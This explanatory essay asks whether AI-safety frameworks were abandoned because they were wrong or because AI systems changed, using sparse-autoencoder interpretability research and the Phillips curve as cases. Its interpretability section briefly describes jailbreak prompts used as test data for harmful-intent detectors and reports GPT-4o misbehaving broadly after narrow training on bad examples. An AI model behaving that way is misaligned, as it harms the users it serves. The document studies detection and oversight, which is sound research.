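# Changing AI systems as a cause of framework turnover distinct from error

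## Two reasons for dropping a framework, and the catch-all hypothesis

A framework is a set of concepts and assumptions that researchers use to describe and predict a class of systems. Researchers sometimes abandon a framework because it was wrong about those systems. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, explained burning as the escape of a substance called phlogiston. Their successors dropped phlogiston because Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry of oxygen explained burning better, though burning itself had not changed. A framework can also fall out of use while it is still correct. Electrical engineers around 1950 knew a great deal about how vacuum tubes age and fail, and nobody has refuted that knowledge. It largely fell out of use because transistors replaced the tubes in most equipment.

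AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, has lost frameworks for both reasons. Its subject has changed more than once since the early 2010s, and researchers dropped or demoted several frameworks as it changed. Whether this record is evidence against today's frameworks depends on why the earlier ones were dropped. A run of mistakes would suggest that today's frameworks are probably mistaken too, and that nobody has yet thought of the right one. But if some of the earlier frameworks were right about systems that developers then stopped building, they are poor evidence that researchers in the field tend to get things wrong.

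Three kinds of AI system figure in this history. A reinforcement-learning (RL) agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a higher reward. The standard examples are the programs that the company DeepMind trained to play Atari games and Go in the 2010s. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Developers then usually add post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps towards a task. Many LLM agents owe part of their skill to reinforcement learning,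 so training by reward has returned in systems that are otherwise very different from the game-playing programs.

### The catch-all hypothesis

In philosophy of science, the catch-all hypothesis is that none of the theories stated so far is correct, and the catch-all probability is the probability someone assigns to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example. A physician listing the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms should add a final entry for any cause not already listed. When researchers discover a new disease, they take it out of that entry and list it separately.

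Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows what the extra line does. Let H₁ to Hₙ be the stated theories, C the catch-all and E the evidence, and suppose that the theories exclude one another, so that exactly one line of the list is true. Then for any stated theory Hᵢ:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / [ P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) P(E | Hₙ) + P(C) P(E | C) ]

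P(Hᵢ) is the prior, the probability of the theory before the evidence. P(E | Hᵢ) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the theory given the evidence.

The last term is the difficult one, because the catch-all makes no predictions of its own. With a stated theory, one can use its predictions to work out, or at least argue about, how likely it makes the evidence. The catch-all consists of every theory that nobody has written down, and its likelihood is the average of the probability of E given K over each unstated theory K, weighted by K's share of the catch-all. Some of those theories would make the evidence certain and others would rule it out, and nobody can supply the weights. Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the question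 of what this likelihood is "utterly intractable", because answering it would require predicting the future of science.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and checks each with a test strip for Salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five strips come out positive. The likelihood of that result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she starts with equal priors and no catch-all hypothesis, she ends up more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

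If the inspector adds a catch-all hypothesis, she might start with probabilities of 0.3 for the careful kitchen, 0.3 for the careless one and 0.4 for something she has not thought of. These figures are only illustrative. If the theories in the catch-all give five positives an average chance of one in a million, the careless kitchen ends at 99.6%. If they give it one chance in 32, the same as five heads in five tosses of a coin, the careless kitchen ends at 0.8%. The two calculations differ only in the chance that the catch-all gives to the evidence, which the inspector does not know how to estimate.

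Salmon avoided the problem by comparing stated theories only with each other. The denominators cancel in the ratio of two posteriors, which removes the catch-all. The careless-kitchen theory is then about three million times more probable than the careful-kitchen theory, regardless of the catch-all. But the inspector can't tell from this ratio whether to believe either theory. Rowbottom argues that a theory's lead over its known rivals has no obvious connection with its being close to the truth, unless one also has grounds for thinking that no serious rival is missing.

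### Making room for a new theory

The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the catch-all to this discussion in a 1970 essay, as part of a view that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief subject to some added constraints. He called the main one the tempering condition. As he restates it in *Vindication*, anyone who seriously proposes a hypothesis is entitled to have it start with a prior high enough that the evidence could lead to its acceptance. The catch-all leaves room for hypotheses not yet proposed. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Shimony advised against assigning the catch-all a numerical probability.

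Paul Teller objected that Shimony had never properly defined "seriously proposed". Shimony replied with a rough criterion, based on experience, that a proposal is serious if someone makes it in circumstances that have favoured good hypotheses in the past. He preferred to read this broadly, so that a person without credentials could qualify by meeting the standards that universities and professional societies maintain, and he expected the criterion to change as methods improved. It probably gives less guidance in a young field, where few proposals have had time to succeed or fail.

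Shimony left open how to reassign probabilities when someone proposes a new hypothesis. Suppose the inspector looks at her five positives and thinks of a third explanation, that somebody contaminated the test strips and they would turn positive on anything. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add this explanation, because it only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list, and a hypothesis off the list has probability zero permanently. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second rule. The new theory's prior comes out of the catch-all, as if the theory had been there from the start, which leaves a smaller catch-all. The old theories keep their probabilities relative to one another. One then works out how likely the old evidence is under the new theory and updates as usual.

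With the illustrative figures, the inspector can assign 0.3 of the catch-all's prior to contaminated strips, which leaves 0.1 for whatever else she has missed. Contaminated strips make five positives certain, so their likelihood is 1. The careless kitchen has the same prior but a likelihood of 0.00032, so the new theory is 3,125 times more probable. The careless kitchen is still three million times more probable than the careful one, but both are now improbable. The inspector also learns something about her old catch-all that she could not have known earlier. Three quarters of it consisted of a theory that made the evidence certain, so its likelihood was at least 0.75, and the probability of the careless kitchen should never have been more than about 0.03%.

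This tidy result depends on the figure of 0.4, but Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all no definite value. They leave it indefinite to answer the philosopher John Earman's objection that if each new theory draws its prior from a fixed reserve, later theories get smaller and smaller priors, until a new one has hardly any chance. In ordinary periods, the open-minded Bayesian leaves out the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being among the current theories. When a new theory arrives, she brings the catch-all back as a symbol without a value, separates the new theory from it, and leaves it out again.

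In *Bayesian learning*, de Heide (2021) doubts that taking something out of an indefinite quantity limits how much one may take, and also finds that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules fail in the long run. Standard theorems guarantee that a Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will converge on it. Under these rules the guarantee no longer holds, because people can keep proposing hypotheses fitted to data they already have, and each new hypothesis can get credit for fitting those data. De Heide proposes giving a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. The inspector would then have to open a fresh packet of strips. This standard is stricter than the one most scientists apply, but it has some appeal in a field where researchers often propose a framework after observing the systems it describes.

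de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, objects to the caution itself. Many philosophers hold that catch-alls are defective because no principle says how probable they are, and de Canson argues that this gives no good reason to keep them out of ordinary Bayesian reasoning. To think of a new theory, on this view, is to draw a finer distinction inside a possibility that one already allowed for. If that is right, it is at least legitimate to ask how high the catch-all probability should be.

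### Estimates from the history of science

People usually look for an answer in the record of theories that scientists once accepted. The classic source is *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan 1981), which attacks scientific realism, the view that the success of mature theories is a sign that they are at least roughly true. It lists once-successful theories that scientists later rejected, among them the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, phlogiston, and caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Philosophers call the argument built on such lists the pessimistic induction. As Magnus (2009) presents it in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, successful past theories typically turned out to be false, so present theories will probably turn out to be false despite their success, and we should therefore not believe them.

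Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, applied the induction to theorists rather than theories. Scientists often argue by elimination, ruling out every explanation but one and accepting the survivor. This works only if the list of explanations was complete. Stanford examined historical episodes in which it was incomplete and later scientists preferred a theory that their predecessors had never considered. Such a theory is an unconceived alternative, one that fits the evidence at least as well as the accepted theory but that nobody has yet formulated. Stanford infers from this record that present scientists are missing alternatives too. Magnus sees a practical advantage in this version, because nobody knows how to count the theories that existed between 1800 and 1850, but there was a definite number of scientists.

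*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* connects Stanford's argument with the formula. If there is probably at least one unstated theory as plausible as the best stated one, the catch-all should be about as probable as the best theory, or more so. Suppose each has a probability of 0.3 and known rivals share the remaining 0.4. If an experiment then rules out every known rival without favoring either the best theory or the catch-all, the best theory rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, and elimination can raise it no further. It is also unclear what observation could count against a theory that nobody has stated.

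The same paper raises a point that is in tension with the carving rule. When the inspector thought of contaminated strips, her catch-all fell from 0.4 to 0.1. But she had also learned that her list had lacked its best entry, which gave her some reason to suspect that it still lacked others. A new theory may therefore leave the catch-all as high as before, or raise it. In this way, a history of abandoned frameworks could make a field less confident in its present ones.

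A well-known realist objection, made by both Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, is that old theories were false as wholes, but the parts responsible for their success survived into the theories that replaced them. On this view, the record is one of gradual correction and gives little support to assigning the catch-all hypothesis a high probability. Stanford's reply, as Magnus reports it, is that people identify the surviving parts only in hindsight, by finding the parts of an abandoned theory that they still believe and crediting those with its success. Nobody has a rule that would have identified those parts at the time, so nobody can say which parts of a present theory to trust. The reply seems right about that, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that some substantial part of a present theory will last, even if no one can yet say which.

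The induction itself also has a gap. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that Stanford's episodes show that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, not that alternatives exist in a given field now. Magnus would limit the argument to cases where scientists reached a theory by elimination and have no good reason to think they considered every serious candidate. That seems the most defensible reading, and it means that the argument's force depends on the details of each case.

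### When the object of study changes

Both inductions rely on the assumption that the thing under study stayed the same while theories about it changed. That assumption is safe in Stanford's chosen domains, which Magnus lists as matters such as the constitution of matter, the remote history of the Earth and the far reaches of the universe. None of these changed because scientists revised their theories. The assumption holds even when the evidence expands greatly. Magnus points out that in 1785 physicists had observed only bodies moving too slowly to show the effects of special relativity. Later physicists had evidence from much faster motion, but relativity was already true of the slow bodies, and Newton's mechanics had been slightly wrong about them all along.

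Medicine shows what happens when the assumption fails. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium caused many stomach ulcers. It had already been infecting patients, so physicians who blamed stress and acid had been wrong about those cases. In 2020 physicians had to add Covid-19 to their lists of causes of pneumonia. A physician who left it off in 2015 made no mistake, since no patient had it. Both causes came out of the catch-all at the bottom of the list, and a historian counting revisions would count two, but only the ulcer revision is evidence that physicians had been overlooking something.

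The same difference appears in the definition of an unconceived alternative, which must fit the evidence people had at the time at least as well as the theory they accepted. A correct account of systems that did not yet exist need not fit that evidence, because it was about other systems. Economists and other social scientists face this problem more often than physicists do, because they study things that change, such as firms, voters and laws. In AI, the researchers' own colleagues build the systems that replace the ones studied, sometimes within a year or two.

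### Three tests

Turnover occurs when researchers abandon or demote a framework they have used. It is turnover from error if the framework misdescribed the systems it was built for, as in the phlogiston and ulcer cases, and turnover from changed systems if people replaced or altered those systems, as with vacuum tubes. We have to distinguish the two kinds before calculating how much each should change the catch-all probability. The reasons researchers give are useful but not decisive, because it is more comfortable to say that the systems changed than to admit an error.

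The old-system test is whether a framework still holds for the systems it was built for. Phlogiston theory fails this test, because a chemist who burns a piece of metal today will find that the product weighs more than the metal did, while the simple theory predicts that it should weigh less. The engineers' knowledge of vacuum tubes passes, because it still holds for them. The test requires access to the old systems or good records of them, and the result can be hard to interpret when the framework was only ever roughly right.

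A framework can pass this test and still be in error. Suppose the engineers of 1950 had announced that their rules held for every electronic switch anyone would ever build. The rules would still be good for tubes, but the announcement would have been false from the day they made it. The second test therefore concerns the framework's scope, meaning the class of systems its proponents claimed it described. If the framework fails on the new systems, that failure is an error only if its scope included them, even though it took a change of systems to expose it. Scope has to be judged by what people wrote before the change, because anyone can shrink a claim afterwards until only the successful part is left. Stanford's reply to the realists applies to that manoeuvre too.

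The return test can be used only when a property that had disappeared happens to come back, so that one can check whether the framework works again. For example, guitar amplifiers still use vacuum tubes, and the people who repair them still need to know how tubes fail. This is good evidence that the knowledge was about tubes and fell out of use because tubes became scarce. If the old rules had failed on new tubes of the old design, one would suspect that their earlier success had rested on something else.

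These tests are this reference's own, and no author named above proposes them. A different set might sort some cases differently. The answers can also conflict within a single case, because a framework usually contains several claims. Its users may have been wrong about one, right about another whose subject then disappeared, and overconfident about how widely a third would apply. The engineers who made the grand announcement are an example, since they were right about tubes, wrong about switches in general, and out of work mainly because of the transistor.

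## Sparse autoencoders, downgraded by tests on the same kind of system

Researchers lowered their opinion of sparse autoencoders after testing them on the same kind of model they were designed for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool from interpretability, the branch of AI safety that studies what happens inside neural networks. When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret one position, or neuron, at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

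One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but they seldom interfere because any one passage of text involves only a few concepts. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) started from the same hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and both groups used sparse autoencoders to look for the directions.

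### How the method works

Let x be the list of activations at one point in a text. The autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, b is a constant, and fᵢ, which is zero or positive, is the strength of direction i in this piece of text. Researchers call the dictionary's entries "features" or "latents". Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries.

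Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule that computes the strengths, so as to make this loss small on average:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero and is weighted by λ. With λ at zero, the autoencoder could use hundreds of directions for every word, and nobody could interpret the result. Some later versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. The concepts are not specified before training. People or another language model label each direction afterwards by examining the texts that activate it.

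Many of the labels were specific. One direction responded to Arabic script, and another to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which the method would return if the dictionary had no size limit. They took no position on whether a model really consists of features or whether features are just a convenient description, but they did think that features had some existence beyond a single model. When they trained two networks from different random starting points, the typical feature in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

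The strong claim in this work is that the directions are the network's real units of meaning, and that a good enough dictionary would list them. The weak claim is that the dictionary is a useful tool, whether or not its entries are those units.

### Tests of the strong claim

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the strong claim a testable definition. A canonical set of units would be unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

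Sparse autoencoders did badly when tested on whether they find a unique set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 entries, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The older design with the sparsity penalty was more stable across seeds than TopK.

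To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved individual directions from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had missed something. Many directions improved it, in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and for Google's Gemma 2. These gaps are compatible with the 2023 conjecture, which was about an unlimited dictionary, but larger dictionaries also contain more compounds, which is a problem for it. When they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, it split a direction for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

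The loss function explains this. Suppose a network represents a blue square as the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. A dictionary that lists the two separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single "blue square" entry reconstructs the same activations with one strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the compound entry when the dictionary has room for it, even if the network stores colour and shape separately. Enlarging the dictionary adds missing concepts, but also combinations of concepts that were already there.

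### The comparison with linear probes

A dictionary that fails to list the true units might still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to recognize when a user was asking a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, for something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. The second set included kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) that were absent from the training set. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

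The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team expected it to do better on familiar prompts, but thought a probe using only a few autoencoder features might do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental cues.

The opposite happened. On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Probes that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes that used about twenty features fitted them well and handled similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower than the probe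 on the original activations because the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one tool among others. They speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They acknowledged that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect sparse autoencoder might do worse than a linear probe. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the team had used its features to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and removing that cue probably helped the linear probe too.

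The team said this result alone would not have changed its direction, and pointed to similar results elsewhere. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found no general advantage over simple baselines. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how early successes kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline, and adds that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" This study and DeepMind's aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But DeepMind's team had trained and released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders, so it had little to gain from a negative result.

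### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later challenged the evidence that had made the method look good. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check whether autoencoders recovered them. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the true directions.

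They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' components at or near random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a label predicted a feature's behaviour, as judged by a language model, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts. On a test of editing facts inside the model, they scored slightly higher, with 0.73 against 0.72.

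The last comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on the mildest restriction, which still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point and so leaves room for a good deal of learning. With directions completely frozen, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and explicitly not as a verdict against the method. That seems right, since the experiments show that good scores were poor evidence for the strong claim but don't show that the claim is false.

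### A defence, and the method in 2026

The main defence is that the critics tested the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in the negative studies the researcher chooses a concept beforehand and uses the autoencoder to detect it or to steer the model towards it. There are good alternatives for those tasks, such as fitting a probe or writing a prompt. The autoencoder's advantage, they argue, is in discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for.

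One of their examples uses news headlines and the number of readers who engaged with each. An autoencoder turns the headlines into features, and researchers pick out the features that predict engagement. The resulting hypotheses held up statistically more often than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, researchers used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to find that a language model writing a rhyming couplet had a "rabbit" feature active before it began the second line, which ended in that word. Errors also do less damage in this kind of work, because a researcher can check a suggested concept directly and discard it if it fails.

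The distinction is useful but doesn't settle the matter. The headline study is Movva's own earlier work, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also uncover accidental cues in a dataset, which is a discovery task. The couplet finding is harder to dismiss because further experiments that intervened on the model supported it.

Research with these features continued after DeepMind's decision. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use them as evidence that post-training mostly selects a character which the base model had already learned to simulate. They report that autoencoders trained on a base model typically transfer well to the post-trained version. They also cite a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to misbehave broadly after narrow training on bad examples. Researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in the model and could strengthen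 or suppress the misbehaviour by adjusting that feature. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from the base model may be the easiest to interpret, which would make the post-trained model look more similar to the base model than it is.

This requires only that particular features correspond to something that affects the model's behaviour, which researchers can test one feature at a time. DeepMind's team gave up the stronger claim, that autoencoders find a unique and complete dictionary of features. Smith and colleagues wrote that current autoencoders are far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and that it is unclear whether such a set exists. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that by December 2025 the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress on practical tasks. Wiblin, introducing an interview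 with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. The weaker claim survives in a narrower form, as a claim about exploration.

### Error or changed systems

The old-system test goes against the strong claim. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, four years before Bricken and colleagues published their conjecture, and the dictionaries trained on it were neither complete nor atomic. The later critical studies used newer language models of the same general design. Bricken and colleagues had already seen signs of the problem in their original one-layer network, where a single base64 feature became three in a larger dictionary and many more in a still larger one. This weakens the possible objection that none of the studies went back to that network.

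The 2023 paper studied a one-layer network because it was the simplest language model that the researchers did not understand, and they hoped to apply the method to much larger ones. The scope of the claim therefore included GPT-2 and Gemma. But the paper openly labelled the claim a conjecture, so the error was a hopeful guess that many people invested in, which is less serious than the failure of a settled theory. The return test does not apply, because language models never went away.

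DeepMind's original autoencoders were trained on ordinary text, while the harmful-intent test used a chat model in conversation, so post-training might explain the poor result. The team trained the autoencoders further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The change of system therefore probably accounts for some of the shortfall in that experiment. It can't account for the results on GPT-2, and the good transfer that Marks and colleagues report also makes it an unlikely explanation for the rest.

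The strong claim's downgrade therefore counts as turnover from error. It is unusual because no better theory of the units replaced the old one. A linear probe detects harmful intent, but it is not a theory of what the network's concepts are.

Two kinds of evidence would overturn this verdict. If sparse autoencoders turned out to pass the tests on the language models of 2023 and fail only on later ones, changed systems would be the cause of the downgrade. If someone trained a better autoencoder that found the same complete set of indivisible units in GPT-2 every time, the strong claim would have been right, and researchers would have dropped it because their autoencoders were poor.

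Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, go a small way towards the second. They estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a newly trained autoencoder, and found that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface details of the text. In an artificial model, different training runs recovered the same small subspace, such as a plane, but divided it into different directions. The disagreement between seeds is therefore less damaging than it appears from the 30% figure. Some of the real units may also be subspaces, in which case the original claim about single directions would still be wrong.

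## The Phillips curve, a relation that failed when policy changed

The Phillips curve relates unemployment to the growth of wages or, in later versions, of prices. It fit the economy it came from well for decades, then broke down in the 1970s, after inflation had become high and persistent. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, disappointed researchers on the same kind of model they were built for.

### Phillips's curve and the menu

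*The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates* (Phillips, 1958) starts from the idea that a wage is the price of labour. When few people are out of work, firms bid against each other for labour and wages rise quickly, but when many are out of work, wages fall only slowly because workers resist pay cuts. The relation should therefore be a curve, steep at low unemployment and nearly flat at high unemployment.

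Phillips tested this on British data for 1861 to 1913. He sorted the years into six groups by unemployment and averaged each group, so that upswings and downswings would roughly cancel out. Then he fitted a curve to the six averages:

y = 9.638 x^(−1.394) − 0.900

Here x is the unemployment rate and y is yearly wage growth, both in per cent. At 2% unemployment the formula gives wage growth of about 2.8% a year, and at 5.5% it gives almost none.

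The curve fit later years surprisingly well. Between 1925 and 1929 unemployment averaged 10.94% and wages fell by 0.60% a year, while the formula gave a fall of 0.56%. From 1953 to 1957 the formula was never wrong by more than 0.2 percentage points, once Phillips assumed that wages respond to unemployment after seven months. But he chose that delay after seeing the data, and he attributed several years that didn't fit to strikes, wage restraint or a faulty wage index. He also made an exception for years when import prices rose very fast (more than about 13% in his example), because the cost of living would then push wages up directly. He called his conclusions tentative.

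Phillips drew a lesson for policy from his curve. If productivity grows by 2% a year, wages can grow by 2% without raising prices, and on his curve wages grow at that rate when unemployment is a little under 2.5%. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow looked for a similar relation in the United States and drew a curve of inflation against unemployment, which they captioned as a menu of choices. They judged from the years since 1946 that unemployment of 5% or 6% would keep wages growing about as fast as productivity, and that anything lower would mean rising prices.

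Samuelson and Solow's text was more careful than their caption. They thought the American relation had already shifted upwards in the 1940s and 1950s. They also suspected that it depended on what people remembered, so a long period of rising prices might worsen the trade-off. Many readers dropped these qualifications. According to Humphrey's (1986) history of the curve, economists widely interpreted it as a stable and enduring trade-off.

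### Expected inflation

Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, argued that the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment would not last. If a government kept unemployment low and accepted some inflation, workers and firms would learn to expect that inflation and build it into wages and prices. The whole curve would then move up by the full increase in expected inflation. Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1968. According to the encyclopedia entry *Phillips Curve*, he thought Phillips's analysis had a "basic defect" because it did not distinguish money wages from real wages, meaning what the money will buy.

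Economists call the corrected relation the expectations-augmented Phillips curve. In a simple version,

π = πᵉ − b(U − U*)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, U is the unemployment rate and b is a positive number. U* is the unemployment rate at which inflation turns out as people expected. Friedman called it the natural rate.

Suppose that U* is 6%, b is 0.5, and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. As the economy improves and worsens, unemployment moves between 4% and 8%, and inflation moves between 3% and 1%. An economist who plots these years finds that they fall exactly on the line π = 5 − 0.5U. The government assumes it can choose any point on this line and decides to hold unemployment at 4% permanently, accepting 3% inflation. Suppose also that people expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's.

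| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Inflation on the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| 6 | 6% | 7% | 7% | 2% |

The old line is exactly right in the first year, and then its error grows by one percentage point a year. In year 6 the government lets unemployment return to 6%, but inflation stays at 7% because people now expect it. To bring inflation back to 2%, the government would have to hold unemployment at 8% for five years.

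In another encyclopedia entry, Kevin Hoover explains that workers at first take more work when they see their money wages rise, without noticing that prices have risen faster. Once they notice, they ask for raises that keep up with prices, and unemployment returns to its natural rate while inflation stays high.

American figures roughly followed this pattern. Okun (1971), in *The Mirage of Steady Inflation*, cited estimates that holding inflation to 2% by then required 5.5% unemployment, about the rate Samuelson and Solow had associated with stable prices. In 1969 unemployment averaged 3.5% and consumer prices rose 5.5%. In 1975 the figures were 8.5% and 9.1%, and in 1980 they were 7.1% and 13.5%. No downward-sloping curve passes near all three points.

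Oil prices, as well as expectations, contributed to the failure. They jumped in 1973–74 and again at the end of the decade, and Phillips himself had made an exception for sharp rises in import prices. But the trade-off had already worsened when Okun wrote, two years before the first jump. In the late 1970s, Frank Morris opened a Boston Fed conference by saying that governments were making economic policy in "at least a partial vacuum of economic theory".

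### Lucas's argument

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), extended the warning from one curve to economic models in general. Economists of the time described the economy with equations of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x covers outside influences, including the taxes and other things that policy sets, and ε is a random shock. θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the slope of a Phillips curve, that economists estimated from past data. To compare two policies they kept θ the same and put in different values of x.

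Lucas's argument against this, now known as the Lucas critique, has four steps:

1. The equations in F summarise people's decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest.
2. Sensible decisions depend on what people expect to happen to their incomes, taxes and prices.
3. Those expectations depend partly on how the government usually behaves, which Lucas represents by a second list of numbers, λ.
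4. A change in λ therefore changes people's expectations and decisions, and so changes θ.

One should write θ(λ) instead of θ, and an estimate made under one policy need not hold under another.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Existing estimates of its effect assumed that firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit typically off for five years and then on for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though he thought a more realistic model would give a somewhat smaller figure. The two calculations use the same firms and technology, and differ only in the rule that firms expect the government to follow.

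Lucas's Phillips curve example shows that policy can change the slope of the relation as well as its position. A seller sees the price of her own product rise and can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. She raises output only in proportion to the share of the rise she attributes to her own market. The correct share is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, she attributes half the rise to her own market. If erratic policy then triples σ², she attributes only a quarter, and the same surprise in prices has half its former effect on output.

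Lucas wrote that his case rested on the difference between the economy's true structure before a policy change and its true structure after. He did not accuse the modellers of describing the old economy badly, and he praised their short-term forecasts. He noted that Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the upward shift of the curve that followed. The old line in the table is similarly right for one year.

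### Autonomy

Lucas admitted that little in his essay was new. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had already described the general problem in terms of "autonomy", a word he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. Suppose someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each throttle position. The relation between throttle and speed may be very accurate, and a driver could use it to hold a given speed. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the engine changes. Haavelmo said such a relation has little autonomy. The laws of friction and heat have much more, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the other parts.

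He defined a relation's degree of autonomy by imagining every structure an economy might plausibly have. The larger the share of those structures in which the relation holds, the more autonomous it is. This is different from how long the relation lasts in practice, because a relation with little autonomy can last for a century if nothing disturbs it.

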